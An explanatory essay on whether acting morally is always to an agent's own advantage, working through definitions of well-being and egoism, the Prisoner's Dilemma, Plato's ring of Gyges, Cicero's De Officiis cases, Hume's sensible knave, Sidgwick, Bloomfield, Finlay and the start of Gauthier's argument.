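# Advantage and Moral Goodness in Agents With and Without Moral Systems

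## What do "advantageous", "morally good" and "moral system" mean?

One of the oldest questions in ethics is whether what benefits an agent coincides with what is morally good. Ancient philosophers largely assumed that a person's strongest reason is always to advance her own well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that they therefore had to show why anyone has reason to be moral, since morality concerns the interests of other people. Game theorists, psychologists, biologists and people who train artificial agents have since taken up the question. The answer may depend on whether the agent accepts any standard of conduct besides its own advantage.

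A woman is selling her car to a stranger. She knows that the gearbox will fail within a few months. The buyer doesn't, and telling him would lower the price by $1,500. She is about to move abroad, and no one will ever trace the fault back to her. Ordinary morality requires her to tell him. A disadvantageous act is one that leaves the agent worse off than an alternative open to her, with no later compensation, so telling him is disadvantageous if nothing later in her life makes up for the lost money. A conflict case is a situation in which the morally required act is disadvantageous. Philosophers disagree about whether there are any conflict cases, and part of the disagreement is about what the words mean.

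### Advantage

An agent's advantage, which philosophers also call self-interest, welfare or well-being, is whatever makes things go better for the agent over its whole future. It can differ from immediate gain. If the same seller dealt in cars for a living in a village, hiding the fault would still earn her 1,500 dollars this week, but the buyer would talk, and she would lose customers for years. Telling him would then be prudence, which means acting on one's long-term advantage, and the conflict would disappear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) describes the same pattern with promises, where keeping an inconvenient one is a burden now but earns trust later. The pattern doesn't extend to a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others, because he won't live to benefit.

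Advantage is also different from motive. Stephen Finlay (2008), in *Too Much Morality*, points out that a self-interested motive is neither necessary nor sufficient for an act to be in one's self-interest. A seller who hides the fault out of greed may end up in court, and one who discloses it out of honesty may gain a loyal customer.

What it means for things to "go better" depends on the theory of well-being. Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On their view, the seller must weigh the pleasures that 1,500 dollars will buy against the discomfort of a bad conscience. This has the odd result that the same fraud benefits a person more if he has no conscience. Robert Nozick objected to hedonism by imagining a machine that would give someone any experiences she liked, such as writing a great novel, for the rest of her life, without her knowing that they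 were unreal. He thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do things, not just seem to do them. Hedonists can reply that this intuition is useful, since people get more pleasure from activities they value for their own sake.

Desire theorists say that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, but they have had to refine this claim several times. Satisfying a present desire can be bad for a person. A furious boy who holds a gun to his own head to spite his mother would be better off putting it down. Counting satisfied desires over a lifetime also fails. Derek Parfit imagined a free, always available drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which the next dose satisfies. Taking it daily would add thousands of satisfied desires to a life but no obvious benefit. Some theorists therefore appeal to the life a person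 would want if she knew all the relevant facts.

The harder question in the seller's case is which desires count toward her advantage. If all of them do, then a seller who speaks up because she most wants the stranger to get a fair deal has served her own advantage, and so has the soldier on the grenade. Every deliberate act would then be advantageous, and there would be no conflict cases by definition. The usual remedy is to count only self-regarding desires, such as the desire for one's own pleasure, although philosophers dispute exactly which desires are self-regarding.

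A third group, the objective list theorists, name goods such as knowledge or friendship that benefit a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. If virtue belongs on the list, lying itself deprives the seller of part of her own good. That would reduce or remove the conflict, but these theorists would need to show that virtue does belong there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism gives a reason for doubt. If all of someone's preferences favour ignoring other people's troubles, and none of them rests on a false belief, it is implausible that her welfare "really" lies in helping, though she may still have a duty to help.

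Most philosophers assume that one account of well-being applies to every being whose life can go well or badly, including animals and perhaps AI systems. Whether an artificial agent's reward counts as its advantage is a separate question.

### Moral goodness

Moral goodness is the worth of an act, a motive or a character by a moral standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on well-being distinguishes moral goodness from advantage with the example of donating to a development charity. The donation may be morally good, and its effects may be good for the people who receive it. Whether donating is also good for the donor is an open question. Even if it always is, "morally good" and "good for the donor" mean different things.

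An act can also have good effects without being right, or be right without having a good motive. Suppose the seller keeps quiet about the gearbox, the car breaks down, and the buyer meets his future wife in the town where he is stranded. The effects are good, but the act is still wrong. Or suppose she tells him about the gearbox, but only because she has heard that his sister is a lawyer and fears a lawsuit. She does the right thing, but she deserves no moral credit for her motive.

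Evidence that right acts are advantageous does not show that having a good character is advantageous. Customers reward honest dealing, but they often cannot see the motive behind it and may not care. Someone who acts for long enough as if she cared about other people will probably get the benefits of cooperation whether or not she does.

Some good acts are not morally required. The philosopher Bernard Gert held that charity is always morally good but that failing to be charitable is not immoral. On his view, a person who gives away half her income may end up worse off, but this is not a conflict case, because she could have kept the money without doing anything wrong.

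### Moral systems, and agents without one

A moral system is a set of principles that an agent accepts as binding and that can require it to act against its own advantage. This is close to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* calls the descriptive sense of "morality", meaning a code that a society, group or individual actually accepts. In the normative sense, "morality" refers to the code that all rational people would endorse under specified conditions, even if nobody has ever lived by it.

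A moral system's principles must be able to go against the agent's advantage, so codes of prudence do not qualify. A rule about saving for old age would not be a moral rule even if every rational person endorsed it. A person's own morality must also be a guide she would be willing for others to follow. A swindler's policy of cheating whenever it is safe does not meet this condition, because he makes his living from people who do not share it.

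A moral system can be a bad one. Some societies rank loyalty to the group above avoiding harm to outsiders, and a gang member who goes to prison rather than inform on his friends is giving up his freedom for a principle. Spielthenner, in *The Nature of Morality*, says that even the Devil has a morality if he desires human misery as an end in itself, which makes him immoral but not amoral. For Spielthenner, an agent has a morality if other people's attitudes, meaning what they are for or against, matter to the agent as such and not only as means. An agent can therefore have a morality without a moral system, for example a person who acts from pity and holds no principles. An enlightened egoist has no morality in this sense, even if she studies other people's wishes closely, because she does so only for her own success.

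An agent can lack a moral system because it cannot grasp moral claims, like an infant or a wasp, or because it grasps them but is unmoved, like an amoralist. An agent that follows moral rules only when doing so benefits it also lacks one. In the village, a dealer of this kind behaves just like an honest one until the sale before the move abroad. By contrast, the seller who accepts that she ought to speak up, keeps quiet, and is later ashamed does have a moral system, even though she has broken it.

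An agent can lack a moral system without being selfish. A parent, for example, may make sacrifices for a child out of love, without accepting any principle that requires them. Still, an agent whose only standard of conduct is its own advantage is the hardest test of the claim that moral goodness is always advantageous.

### Three claims called egoism

Psychological egoism is the descriptive claim that each person has only one ultimate aim, her own welfare. It allows for helping others as a means to that end, and for weakness of will. But it rules out acting from duty alone, so if it were true, nobody could do the right thing in a conflict case simply because it was right.

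The soldier on the grenade looks like a counterexample to psychological egoism. An egoist can answer that he could not have borne the guilt of surviving. That may be true of some soldiers but hardly of all, and such guilt seems to presuppose that he already cared about doing right. In experiments, the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues found that people who feel more empathy help more, and then tested the selfish explanations one at a time. High-empathy subjects helped no less when they had an easy way to escape their own distress, or when they believed that no one would know what they had done. Critics have asked whether the subjects believed that leaving the room would end their distress, so the result is not conclusive, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism calls the experiments "very bad news" for the theory. Gregory Kavka's weaker "predominant egoism" is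 easier to believe. It holds that people act unselfishly only rarely, and mostly when the sacrifice is small and the gain to others large, or when friends, family or favourite causes benefit.

Rational egoism holds that a person ought to do whatever maximizes her own advantage. This "ought" concerns what she has reason to do and is not specifically moral. On this view, the seller ought to keep quiet. The main rival to rational egoism, the instrumental theory, holds that she ought to do what best satisfies her preferences, whatever they are about. If the seller cares more about the stranger than about 1,500 dollars, speaking up is rational under the instrumental theory but irrational under rational egoism.

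Parfit gave another argument against rational egoism. A rational egoist must contribute now to a pension she does not yet want, because the timing of a benefit does not matter. If timing does not matter because only the amount of good matters, then it should not matter who receives the benefit either, which contradicts rational egoism.

Ethical egoism holds that people *morally* ought to maximize their own advantage. On this view, the seller has a duty to stay silent. Philosophers dispute whether this is a moral theory. It does issue prescriptions, and they are the same for everyone in relevantly similar circumstances. But it never requires an uncompensated sacrifice, and some philosophers think a morality sometimes must. It also gives no neutral ranking of outcomes. If two people would each benefit from the last seat at a hockey game, ethical egoism implies that each of them ought to take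 it, but it doesn't settle which of them should have it. And a consistent ethical egoist would be unlikely to recommend the doctrine to others, or to blame people for violating it, since she might benefit when they do.

An ethical egoist can challenge each of these conditions, and there is no agreed definition of morality to settle the dispute. Ethical egoism is not a moral system under the definition above because it cannot require an act against the agent's advantage. Excluding it is partly a choice of words, but if it counted, advantage and moral duty would coincide by definition for anyone who adopted it, and there would be nothing left to investigate.

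### How advantage and goodness could be related

There are four main possibilities.

- **Identity.** Advantage and moral goodness are one and the same thing. Ethical egoism gets there by reducing duty to advantage. One could also start from the other end and claim that a person's advantage consists in nothing except virtue.
- **Constant agreement without identity.** The two are different properties that always go together, as having a heart and having kidneys do. A god who unfailingly repaid every sacrifice would bring this about.
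- **Frequent agreement.** Acting well usually pays, because people need one another's cooperation, but conflict cases occur.
- **Independence.** Knowing that an act is right tells one nothing about whether it pays.

One genuine conflict between advantage and moral goodness is enough to refute both the view that they are identical and the view that they always agree. One case can't show whether they often agree or are independent, because that depends on how often they diverge and for whom. The cooperation argument gives some reason to expect frequent agreement among people who can help or hurt each other. It gives no reason to expect agreement when a passer-by could easily save a drowning stranger who will never be able to help or hurt her, although ordinary morality requires her to save him. The relation may also differ for acts, motives and whole characters, so the question of whether moral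 goodness is advantageous can have more than one true answer.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the car sale only the seller can cheat, but often both sides can. Suppose a seller and a buyer who will never deal with each other again agree to trade by post, and each must send a parcel before the other's arrives. The seller can send sound goods or junk, and the buyer can send real money or worthless paper. Keeping the bargain is called cooperating, and cheating is called defecting. The table uses the payoffs in the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma*, with the seller's first in each pair.

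| | Buyer cooperates | Buyer defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Seller defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the buyer sends real money, the seller gets 3 for sound goods and 5 for junk. If the buyer sends worthless paper, she gets 0 for sound goods and 1 for junk. She does better by defecting in both cases, so she doesn't need to guess what the buyer will do. The buyer can reason the same way. If both act on this reasoning, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would have got by cooperating. A two-player game like this one is called a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

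The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the standard names for the four payoffs. The lone defector gets the temptation payoff (5), two cooperators each get the reward (3), two defectors each get the punishment (1), and the lone cooperator gets the sucker's payoff (0). The argument about a single round depends only on the order of the numbers, so 100, 12, 11 and 2 would work equally well.

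The numbers have to measure total advantage, including the effects of guilt and lost reputation. If the seller would feel so guilty about cheating that getting real money for junk was worth only 2 to her, she would do better to cooperate when the buyer cooperates, and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

If morality requires people to keep their bargains, each trader is in a conflict case, because honesty gives a payoff 2 lower than cheating when the other side is honest and 1 lower when it is not. But "cooperate" is a label for a move in the game and does not imply moral approval. In the story that gives the game its name, two prisoners under questioning cooperate with each other by keeping silent. Two firms that agree to fix prices can face the same payoffs, and their customers gain when one of the firms defects.

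## Is acting well always to the agent's own advantage?

Anyone who holds that acting well always benefits the agent has to explain away every case where it seems not to, including wrongs that nobody will ever discover. The oldest full attempt is *The Republic*, Plato's dialogue from the fourth century BC. Its main speaker is Plato's teacher Socrates, and Thrasymachus, a travelling teacher of rhetoric, makes the first serious challenge.

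### The ring of Gyges

Thrasymachus defines justice as the advantage of the stronger. He argues that in every city the people in power make laws that suit themselves, so anyone who obeys the law benefits them rather than himself. He thinks injustice benefits the unjust person, especially on a large scale. People punish and despise a man who steals a little and gets caught, but they call a man happy if he takes the citizens' money and enslaves them. As Buenting puts the point in *Revisiting Thrasymachus Challenge*, a just man will always lose out to unjust partners.

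Socrates' quick answers don't satisfy Plato's brother Glaucon. Glaucon doesn't agree with Thrasymachus, but he wants to hear a proper refutation, so he makes the case for injustice as strong as he can. He begins by asking what sort of good justice is. People want some things only for their own sake, such as harmless pleasures, and others only for their results, such as medical treatment. They want health for both reasons. Most people think of justice as they do medical treatment. They find being just unpleasant, but put up with it for the sake of a good reputation. Socrates thinks justice is more like health, so he has to show that it benefits a just person even without the reputation.

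On the common view that Glaucon describes, justice is a compromise. The best thing for anyone is to wrong others with impunity, and the worst is to suffer wrongs without being able to retaliate. Most people can't get the best and are afraid of the worst, so they agree not to wrong one another. If that is all justice is, a person who could safely break the agreement would be foolish to keep it.

Glaucon then tells the story of a shepherd, whom later writers call Gyges, who finds a gold ring that makes him invisible when he turns it inward. He uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon says that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, they would end up behaving the same way.

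Glaucon's prediction that everyone would use the ring doesn't settle what is advantageous, since they might all be worse off for using it. So he also asks Socrates which of two men has the happier life. One is completely unjust, but so skilful that everyone believes he is just. He holds office, marries into whatever family he likes, profits from every deal, and can afford splendid sacrifices to the gods. The other is completely just, but everyone believes until he dies that he is unjust. They whip him, put him on the rack, burn out his eyes and impale him. Glaucon's brother Adeimantus adds that an appeal to divine punishment won't help, since the poets say that sacrifices and prayers can win the gods over. He asks what justice and injustice do to the soul of the person who has them.

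### Plato's answer and Sachs's objection

Socrates answers by describing an ideal city and then looking for the same structure in a single person, an argument Penner sets out in *Platonic Justice and What We Mean by ‘Justice’*. A city is just when each of its three classes (rulers, soldiers and producers) does its own work and leaves the others to theirs. The soul also has three parts: reason, appetite, and a "spirited" part that is the source of anger and pride. A person is just when reason rules in the interest of the whole soul, spirit supports it, and appetite goes along. Injustice is a disorder of these parts, as illness is a disorder of the body. Food, wealth and power do no good to someone whose health is ruined, and Socrates concludes that they do no good to someone whose soul is ruined either. Later in the dialogue, Plato describes a tyrant who is "truly poor" despite his power,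 because he has more desires than he can ever satisfy and lives in constant fear.

Plato's comparison of a well-ordered soul to a healthy body is too weak to show that acting well is always to the agent's own advantage. Health comes in degrees, and people sensibly trade some of it for other things, as when a miner accepts a lasting cough for wages he couldn't earn above ground. If disorder in the soul also comes in degrees, a small fraud might damage the soul only a little and bring a large gain. The tyrant's misery is no evidence against this, because his soul is about as disordered as a soul can be.

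David Sachs raised a more basic objection in *A Fallacy in Plato's Republic* (1963). By justice, Thrasymachus and Glaucon mean not stealing, cheating, killing and so on, but Plato argues that people with well-ordered souls are happier. As the blog post *Minding the Gap* (2005) explains, he then needs to show that everyone with a well-ordered soul is also just in the ordinary sense, and that everyone who is just in that sense has a well-ordered soul. Without the first connection, the benefit of a well-ordered soul is no argument against stealing, and without the second, being honest doesn't guarantee that benefit. Sachs thought that Plato had established neither.

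An accountant might steal a small sum from his firm every month. He is patient and unafraid, lives modestly, and never takes enough for anyone to notice. He seems firmly governed by reason. The blog *a community of parts* (2023) quotes Sachs as saying that Plato has at most ruled out crimes that people commit in "a foolish, unintelligent, cowardly, or uncontrolled way".

The same blog discusses whether Plato deals with this problem in Book VII, where he says that some wicked people have very sharp minds and use them for evil. So a person can be clever without being ruled by reason. On this reading, the accountant uses his reason to serve his appetite for money, however calmly he does it. Plato also argues in Book VI that desires are like water in a channel, so the more that flows toward learning, the less is left for money. A real philosopher would not want the things that thieves want. But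 Plato doesn't show that she couldn't steal for some other purpose, such as paying for her research. His reply also covers very few people. Penner points out that most citizens of the ideal city are not just in Plato's sense, so an ordinary honest shopkeeper would have no assurance that her honesty benefits her.

Penner rejects Sachs's charge on different grounds. Some early Greeks called epilepsy the Sacred Disease because they thought it was possession by a spirit. When a child had a seizure, the parents wanted help with whatever the disease really was, even if they were wrong about its nature. In the same way, Penner argues, Thrasymachus was talking about whatever justice really is, so if Plato is right about its nature, he has not changed the subject. This is a good answer to the charge that Plato plays on two meanings of a word, but it doesn't help the woman selling a car with a failing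 gearbox. Penner thinks that justice, for Plato, is a self-interested state of the soul and not a moral virtue at all. The seller wants to know whether she will be better off if she tells the buyer, and she can't infer that from the benefits of inner order until someone shows that inner order requires telling him.

*The Republic* itself contains an apparent conflict between justice and advantage. In Book VII, the philosophers who have completed their education must give up full-time study and take turns governing. Glaucon protests that this forces a worse life on them when they could have a better one. Socrates answers that the law is meant to make the whole city happy, and that the philosophers owe the city for their education. Neither point shows that governing is better for them. Some readers reply on Plato's behalf that refusing to return what they owe would disorder the philosophers'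 souls. Unless that is true, even the best people are sometimes worse off for acting justly.

### Cicero on the honourable and the useful

The Roman statesman Cicero made a stronger claim than Plato, who mainly compared just and unjust lives. Cicero held that no dishonourable act is ever useful to the person who does it. He argued for this in the third book of *On Duties* (*De Officiis*), which he wrote for his son in 44 BC. The Greek Stoic Panaetius had promised in *On Appropriate Action* to explain how to decide what to do when the honourable seems to clash with the useful. He lived for thirty years after publishing the rest of the work but never wrote that part, so Cicero wrote it himself.

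Cicero's main argument has two premises. The first is that the honourable is either the only good, as the Stoics thought, or so great a good that everything else together weighs almost nothing against it, as Aristotle's followers thought. The second is that whatever is good is useful. It follows that whatever is honourable is useful, and that no profit could make up for a dishonourable act. Cicero asks his son to grant the first premise without proof, as mathematicians ask readers to grant axioms, and he admits that people who measure good by pleasure could find real clashes between the honourable and the useful.

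The argument has a gap even if Cicero's son grants the premise. An honourable act could be the best thing in the world without being the best thing for the person who does it, just as a donation can be good without being good for the donor. At one point Cicero closes the gap by definition. He makes the honourable the measure of the useful, so that the two words differ only in sound. His claim is then true, but a swindler can accept it and carry on as before, using another word for the money, comfort and safety he used to call useful. Cicero knew that he was using "useful" differently from other people. He quotes the poet Ennius, who wrote that a wise man's wisdom is in vain if he cannot benefit himself, and agrees with the line provided that he and Ennius mean the same thing by "benefit".

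A defender of Cicero could borrow Penner's point about the Sacred Disease (epilepsy) and argue that people who pursue their advantage want what is really good for them, but can be wrong about what that is. On this view, Cicero may have discovered something about advantage rather than merely redefined it. But a doctor who thought epilepsy was a disorder of the brain could look for evidence that would persuade people who believed in possession. Cicero would likewise need evidence of harm that someone who cared nothing for honour could recognise.

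Some of Cicero's arguments try to show that acting well is always to the agent's own advantage. He compares society to a body. If each limb tried to strengthen itself by taking its neighbour's health, the whole body would die, and society would likewise collapse if everyone robbed their neighbours. This gives everyone a reason to want a rule against robbery, but it doesn't give a particular robber a reason to keep the rule, because society will survive one more robbery. Cicero also describes the fear, enemies and guilty conscience of a man who has made himself master of Rome, meaning Julius Caesar, whom senators had assassinated in March 44 BC. Tyrants may well suffer in this way, but a person who cheats quietly in a small matter has much less to fear.

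Cicero also discusses the ring of Gyges. Some philosophers refused to say what they would do with it because no such ring could exist. Cicero answers that it doesn't matter whether the ring could exist. If they would do wrong once they were certain of getting away with it, they are criminals at heart, and if they wouldn't, they agree that people should avoid wrongdoing because it is wrong. This is a fair test of someone's motives, but it doesn't show whether acting well is to his advantage, since a man who throws the ring away may be giving up a great deal.

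### The grain merchant, the house seller and Regulus

Much of the book consists of cases. In one, an honest merchant from Alexandria arrives at Rhodes with a full cargo of grain during a famine, when grain is selling at an enormous price. On the way he passed several other grain ships bound for Rhodes, so he knows there will soon be plenty, but the Rhodians don't. Should he tell them, or sell first?

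Two Stoics disagreed about cases like this. According to Cicero, Diogenes of Babylon held that a seller must declare any defects the law requires him to and must not lie, but may otherwise get the best price he can. Diogenes argued that not revealing something is different from concealing it. The merchant isn't telling the Rhodians about the nature of the gods either, he said, and knowing that would benefit them more than knowing the price of wheat. His pupil Antipater held that the merchant must tell them everything, because nature has joined people together so that each person's interest is also the community's. Diogenes replied that on this principle nobody could sell anything, and everyone would have to give their goods away.

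Diogenes and Antipater disagree about what honesty requires of the merchant and where his interest lies, but neither advises him to do wrong because it pays. Diogenes removes the conflict between duty and interest by defining the merchant's duty narrowly enough to leave him his profit, while Antipater removes it by changing what counts as the merchant's advantage so that it includes the Rhodians' interest. In the usual sense of "advantage", a merchant who sells at the famine price does better than one who speaks up first.

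*De Officiis* sides with Antipater. Cicero defines concealment as trying, for your own profit, to keep others from learning something it is in their interest to know. The merchant does this, whereas someone who keeps quiet about the nature of the gods usually makes no profit from it. Cicero reaches the same verdict on a man who sells a house without mentioning the vermin in the bedrooms and the unsound timber, a case close to that of the car with the failing gearbox. He argues that silence isn't useful to the seller because it earns him the names of sly, shifty and fraudulent. The harm could be that people will call him these things, which depends on their finding out, or that the names will be true of him, which counts against his advantage only if honour is already part of it.

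The law can make honesty more profitable than deceit. In Cicero's *De Officiis*, Roman priests ordered Tiberius Claudius Centumalus to pull down parts of his house because its height blocked their view. He promptly sold the house without mentioning the order. The buyer took him to court, and the judge, Marcus Cato, made Centumalus cover the loss. After a ruling like that, a seller who hides a known defect may lose more than he gains. But the law has gaps. In another of Cicero's examples, Pythius, a banker in Syracuse, told the local fishermen to fish in front of his villa on the day a rich visitor, Canius, came to dinner. Canius thought the place was full of fish and paid Pythius's full asking price for the villa. The next day there were no boats. Canius could do nothing, because the jurist Aquilius had not yet introduced a legal procedure for fraud. Cicero insists that nothing so full of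 vice could be useful to Pythius, but he mentions no loss to him apart from the vice itself.

The story of Marcus Atilius Regulus leaves even less room for hidden benefits. Carthage captured this Roman general and sent him to Rome after he swore to return unless the Romans released certain noble prisoners. He advised the senate not to release them, because they were young, valuable officers and he was old. Then he went back to Carthage, knowing that his captors would torture him, and died there. Historians doubt that this happened, but the story is a fair test of the claim either way.

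According to Cicero, Regulus's critics said that the gods are never angry, so he had no punishment to fear for breaking his oath, and that even an angry Jupiter could not have hurt him more than he hurt himself. They also said that people should choose the lesser of two evils, and that an oath an enemy extorts by force isn't binding. Cicero replies that an oath binds because of good faith and not because of fear, and that the laws of war require people to keep faith even with an enemy. As for the torture, he says the critics would be right if pain were the only evil, but the best philosophers hold that pain is either no evil at all or a smaller one than doing wrong.

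So the answer depends on the theory of well-being. A hedonist can say that Regulus gained by going back only if staying at home would have been more painful than torture. A desire theorist can say so if Regulus cared more about his oath than about anything else, and if that desire counts as self-regarding. An objective list theorist can include virtue on the list, but friendship, knowledge and years of life are normally on it too, and virtue would have to outweigh any quantity of them for acting well always to be to the agent's advantage. Few theorists give virtue that much weight. The Stoics did, and they had to say that Regulus lost nothing good when he lost his family, his freedom and his life. They softened this by saying that such things are worth preferring, although not strictly good. A critic can answer that losing what is worth preferring is what most people mean by being worse off.

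### Butler, Hume and Sidgwick

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, used a more ordinary idea of advantage in *Fifteen Sermons* (1726), where he took a person's interest to be her happiness. He argued that self-love, the general desire for one's own happiness, can't make anyone happy by itself. Happiness also depends on particular desires for other things. A hungry man enjoys eating because he wants food, and a woman who wants her friend to recover is happy when he does. Benevolence, or concern for other people, is one of these particular desires, so it is no more opposed to self-love than hunger or ambition is.

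This refutes the idea that concern for others must be against one's own interest. It doesn't show that such concern always benefits us, because hunger and ambition don't always benefit us either. Butler said only that duty and interest mostly coincide in this world. He thought they coincide completely once we count a future life in which God will make up for any losses. It mattered to him that duty and interest coincide. *Why Should I Be Moral?* (Hooker, 1986) quotes his famous concession that in "a cool hour" we can't justify any pursuit to ourselves until we are convinced that it is for our happiness, or at least not contrary to it.

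Hooker agrees that most people live better if they care strongly about something besides their own good. He calls this a paradox, because such people will sometimes knowingly do what is worse for themselves. Suppose a student's friendships enrich her life, but lead her to sit up all night with a sick friend and fail an important exam the next day. The friendships benefit her even though that particular act may not. Hooker concludes that a limited benevolence is in most people's interest, but he is not convinced that concern for everyone is. He thinks that other moral dispositions, such as an aversion to lying, are in a person's interest only if her society's prevailing moral code requires them. Even then, she would probably be better off if they did not always override her other motives.

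In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume argues that kindness, good humour and friendliness plainly benefit the people who have them. The case for justice is harder to make, because justice consists of general rules about property and promises, and breaking a rule once may bring a large profit without noticeably weakening it. Hume imagines a "sensible knave" who agrees that honesty is generally the best policy and keeps the rules nearly all the time, but breaks them when it is safe and profitable. A century earlier, Thomas Hobbes had given a similar argument to a character he called the Foole.

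Hume admits that it will be difficult to find an answer that convinces someone who thinks this reasoning needs one. He says that honest people value their peace of mind and have an aversion to treachery that no profit can overcome. He adds that knaves who mean to cheat only in moderation tend to give in to a strong temptation and lose their reputation for good. Even a knave who avoids this has given up his good opinion of himself for "worthless toys and gewgaws", when the best pleasures in life, such as conversation and study, cost very little.

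The warning about overreaching gives most people good reason to distrust their own cleverness, but it doesn't prove that every fraud that looks safe is a mistake. The rest of Hume's answer depends on the person's existing character. If the seller of the car is honest, her regret at hiding the fault may outweigh the 1,500 dollars. A knave in her place would regret nothing, and Hume concedes that a man whose heart does not rebel at such conduct has lost a considerable motive to virtue. His answer therefore gives honest people a reason to be glad of their honesty without giving the knave any reason to think he has miscalculated.

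Henry Sidgwick, a Cambridge philosopher, examined the penalties for wrongdoing more systematically in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He took a person's good to be pleasure, so he asked whether doing one's duty always brings the most pleasure. The law punishes only some wrongdoers. Public opinion punishes others, but Sidgwick called its code "manifestly fluctuating and variable" (quoted by Hooker), so it doesn't always reward people for doing what is really right. Conscience troubles some people far more than others, and even a sensitive person might lose less by living with guilt than by dying for a cause. Sidgwick concluded that duty and happiness usually agree in a tolerably well-ordered society, but that experience doesn't show that they always do.

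This troubled him because he found two principles equally reasonable. One is that a person ought to seek her own greatest happiness over her whole life. The other is that she ought to seek the greatest happiness of everyone, since her happiness matters no more than anyone else's from the point of view of the universe. An egoist can decline to take up that point of view. Sidgwick didn't think he could prove her wrong, because the difference between one person and another is real and she has her own life to live. But if the two principles ever require different acts, a person rationally ought to do both, and she can't. Sidgwick called this the dualism of practical reason.

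The two principles would never recommend different acts if God, or some other moral order in the universe, ensured that everyone who did their duty was happier for it in the end. Butler believed this, but Sidgwick could find no proof of it. Sidgwick asked whether we might accept it anyway, because ethics would otherwise contradict itself. He compared it with the unproved assumptions that people accept in science, but he didn't commit himself. His treatment has the merit of leaving "advantage" with something like its ordinary meaning, so that whether doing our duty is always to our advantage depends on a fact about the universe rather than on a definition.

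### Bloomfield and Finlay

Paul Bloomfield has tried to defend the old claim that acting well is always to the agent's advantage without appealing to God. In *The Harm of Immorality* and *Why It's Bad to Be Bad*, both from 2008, he argues that people who act immorally damage their own self-respect, and that nobody can be happy without self-respect. Self-respect here means valuing oneself as a person, not taking pride in one's money or cleverness. A con man treats his victims as if being a person gave them no claim to respect. If it gives them none, he has no ground for thinking that being a person gives him any.

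The con man could say that he values himself for being himself, not for being a person. Bloomfield can reply that this is arbitrary, since no difference between him and his victims justifies it. That seems right, but plenty of people live cheerfully with an arbitrary opinion of themselves. For the argument to work, lacking genuine self-respect has to harm the con man even if he never notices. This idea has some support that doesn't depend on morality, since anyone who agrees with Nozick that plugging into the experience machine would be a mistake already accepts that a life can be worse in ways the person doesn't feel. It is much harder to show that this harm always outweighs what the con man gains. The argument also works better for people who habitually exploit others than for single acts. If a woman who has dealt fairly with people all her life once keeps quiet about a faulty gearbox,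 she has done something she can't justify, but it would be strange to say that she has no self-respect left.

Finlay's *Too Much Morality*, in a volume edited by Bloomfield, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that what people morally ought to do is seldom what is best for them. On his account, an act is in a person's interest to the degree that it promotes a life in which she pursues or achieves things she strongly cares about for their own sake, and finds this rewarding. Being moral may be one of these things, but it doesn't have to be. Finlay accepts the unpleasant implication that if the emperor Tiberius's crimes on Capri filled his life with such pursuits, they were in his interest. He avoids the simpler definition of a person's interest as having "her good", because philosophers who count virtue as part of that good could then argue that acting morally is always best for her, whatever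 else she loses by it.

The other half of Finlay's argument is an unusually demanding view of morality. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, a person who gave a few hundred dollars might have felt she had done her part. Finlay says it would have been morally better to sell her house and give hundreds of thousands, and that people ought to do what is best, just as they ought to take the best route when driving to Chicago. Most people would call such a gift admirable but not obligatory. Finlay thinks people who say this confuse what someone morally ought to do with what others can fairly blame her for not doing. If he is right, nearly everyone with money to spare is in a conflict case most of the time.

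Many philosophers would reject this view of morality, and if they are right, much of the conflict disappears. On Gert's view of charity, for example, keeping the house is not wrong. But some conflict remains, because even ordinary morality, which is far less demanding than Finlay's, requires the seller to tell the buyer about the gearbox. On Finlay's account of self-interest, telling the buyer is bad for her if she would find what she could do with the money more rewarding, over her whole life, than having been honest with a stranger.

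Finlay considers the reply that an agent could change what she finds rewarding. A fan of the Chicago Cubs, who in those years were famous for losing, would probably enjoy life more if he learned to support the New York Yankees. Similarly, an agent who trained herself to care about everyone might come to find a life of moral perfection more rewarding than her present one. Finlay grants that this is possible but thinks it very unlikely. The goals of such a life would come from other people's needs, so it would be a coincidence if it were also the best life for her. In the worst case, meeting those needs might require her to use up everything she has in a single moment. She would also first have to weaken or extinguish many of her present desires, which would be painful and might not succeed.

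The burden of retraining falls mainly on adults, whose tastes are already settled. Parents raising a child can avoid much of it, and they might reasonably ask which character would be best for the child to have. Finlay thinks some moral concern is probably indispensable to a good life for most people, because a life without it is likely to be petty and impoverished. That is a reason to raise a child who cares about others. But there is no obvious reason why the amount of concern that is best for the child should match the amount morality requires.

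## How can everyone gain from rules that cost each person something?

Defenders of morality from Plato to Bloomfield have mostly looked for a benefit to the person who does right, such as inner order or self-respect. Another approach is to admit that doing right can leave a person permanently worse off, and to ask whether people who all accept such losses might still be better off than people who don't.

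In *Morality and Advantage* (1967), David Gauthier pointed out that most of us would expect to be worse off if everyone gave up morality and acted only on prudence, even of the most far-sighted kind. If we are right, morality must benefit people in a way that prudence can't, and Gauthier set out to show how that is possible. He thought that Hobbes was perhaps the first to try, but that Hobbes made his answer unclear by denying that duty and interest ever really conflict.

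### Gauthier's thesis

Gauthier examined the idea that morality is a system of principles that makes everyone better off if everyone accepts and acts on them, yet requires some people to perform disadvantageous acts. He tried to show only that such a system could exist, not that morality is one.

He used "better off" to mean better off than with no system at all, and also better off than with the same system plus an exemption for every act that would be disadvantageous to the person who has to do it. Without the second comparison, a system could qualify even if the sacrifices it required were useless. Suppose a village has a rule against theft, which everyone already has a selfish reason to keep, and a rule that people must burn a tenth of their grain. The villagers might gain so much from the rule against theft that they are better off than with no rules, even though burning the grain does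 nothing for them.

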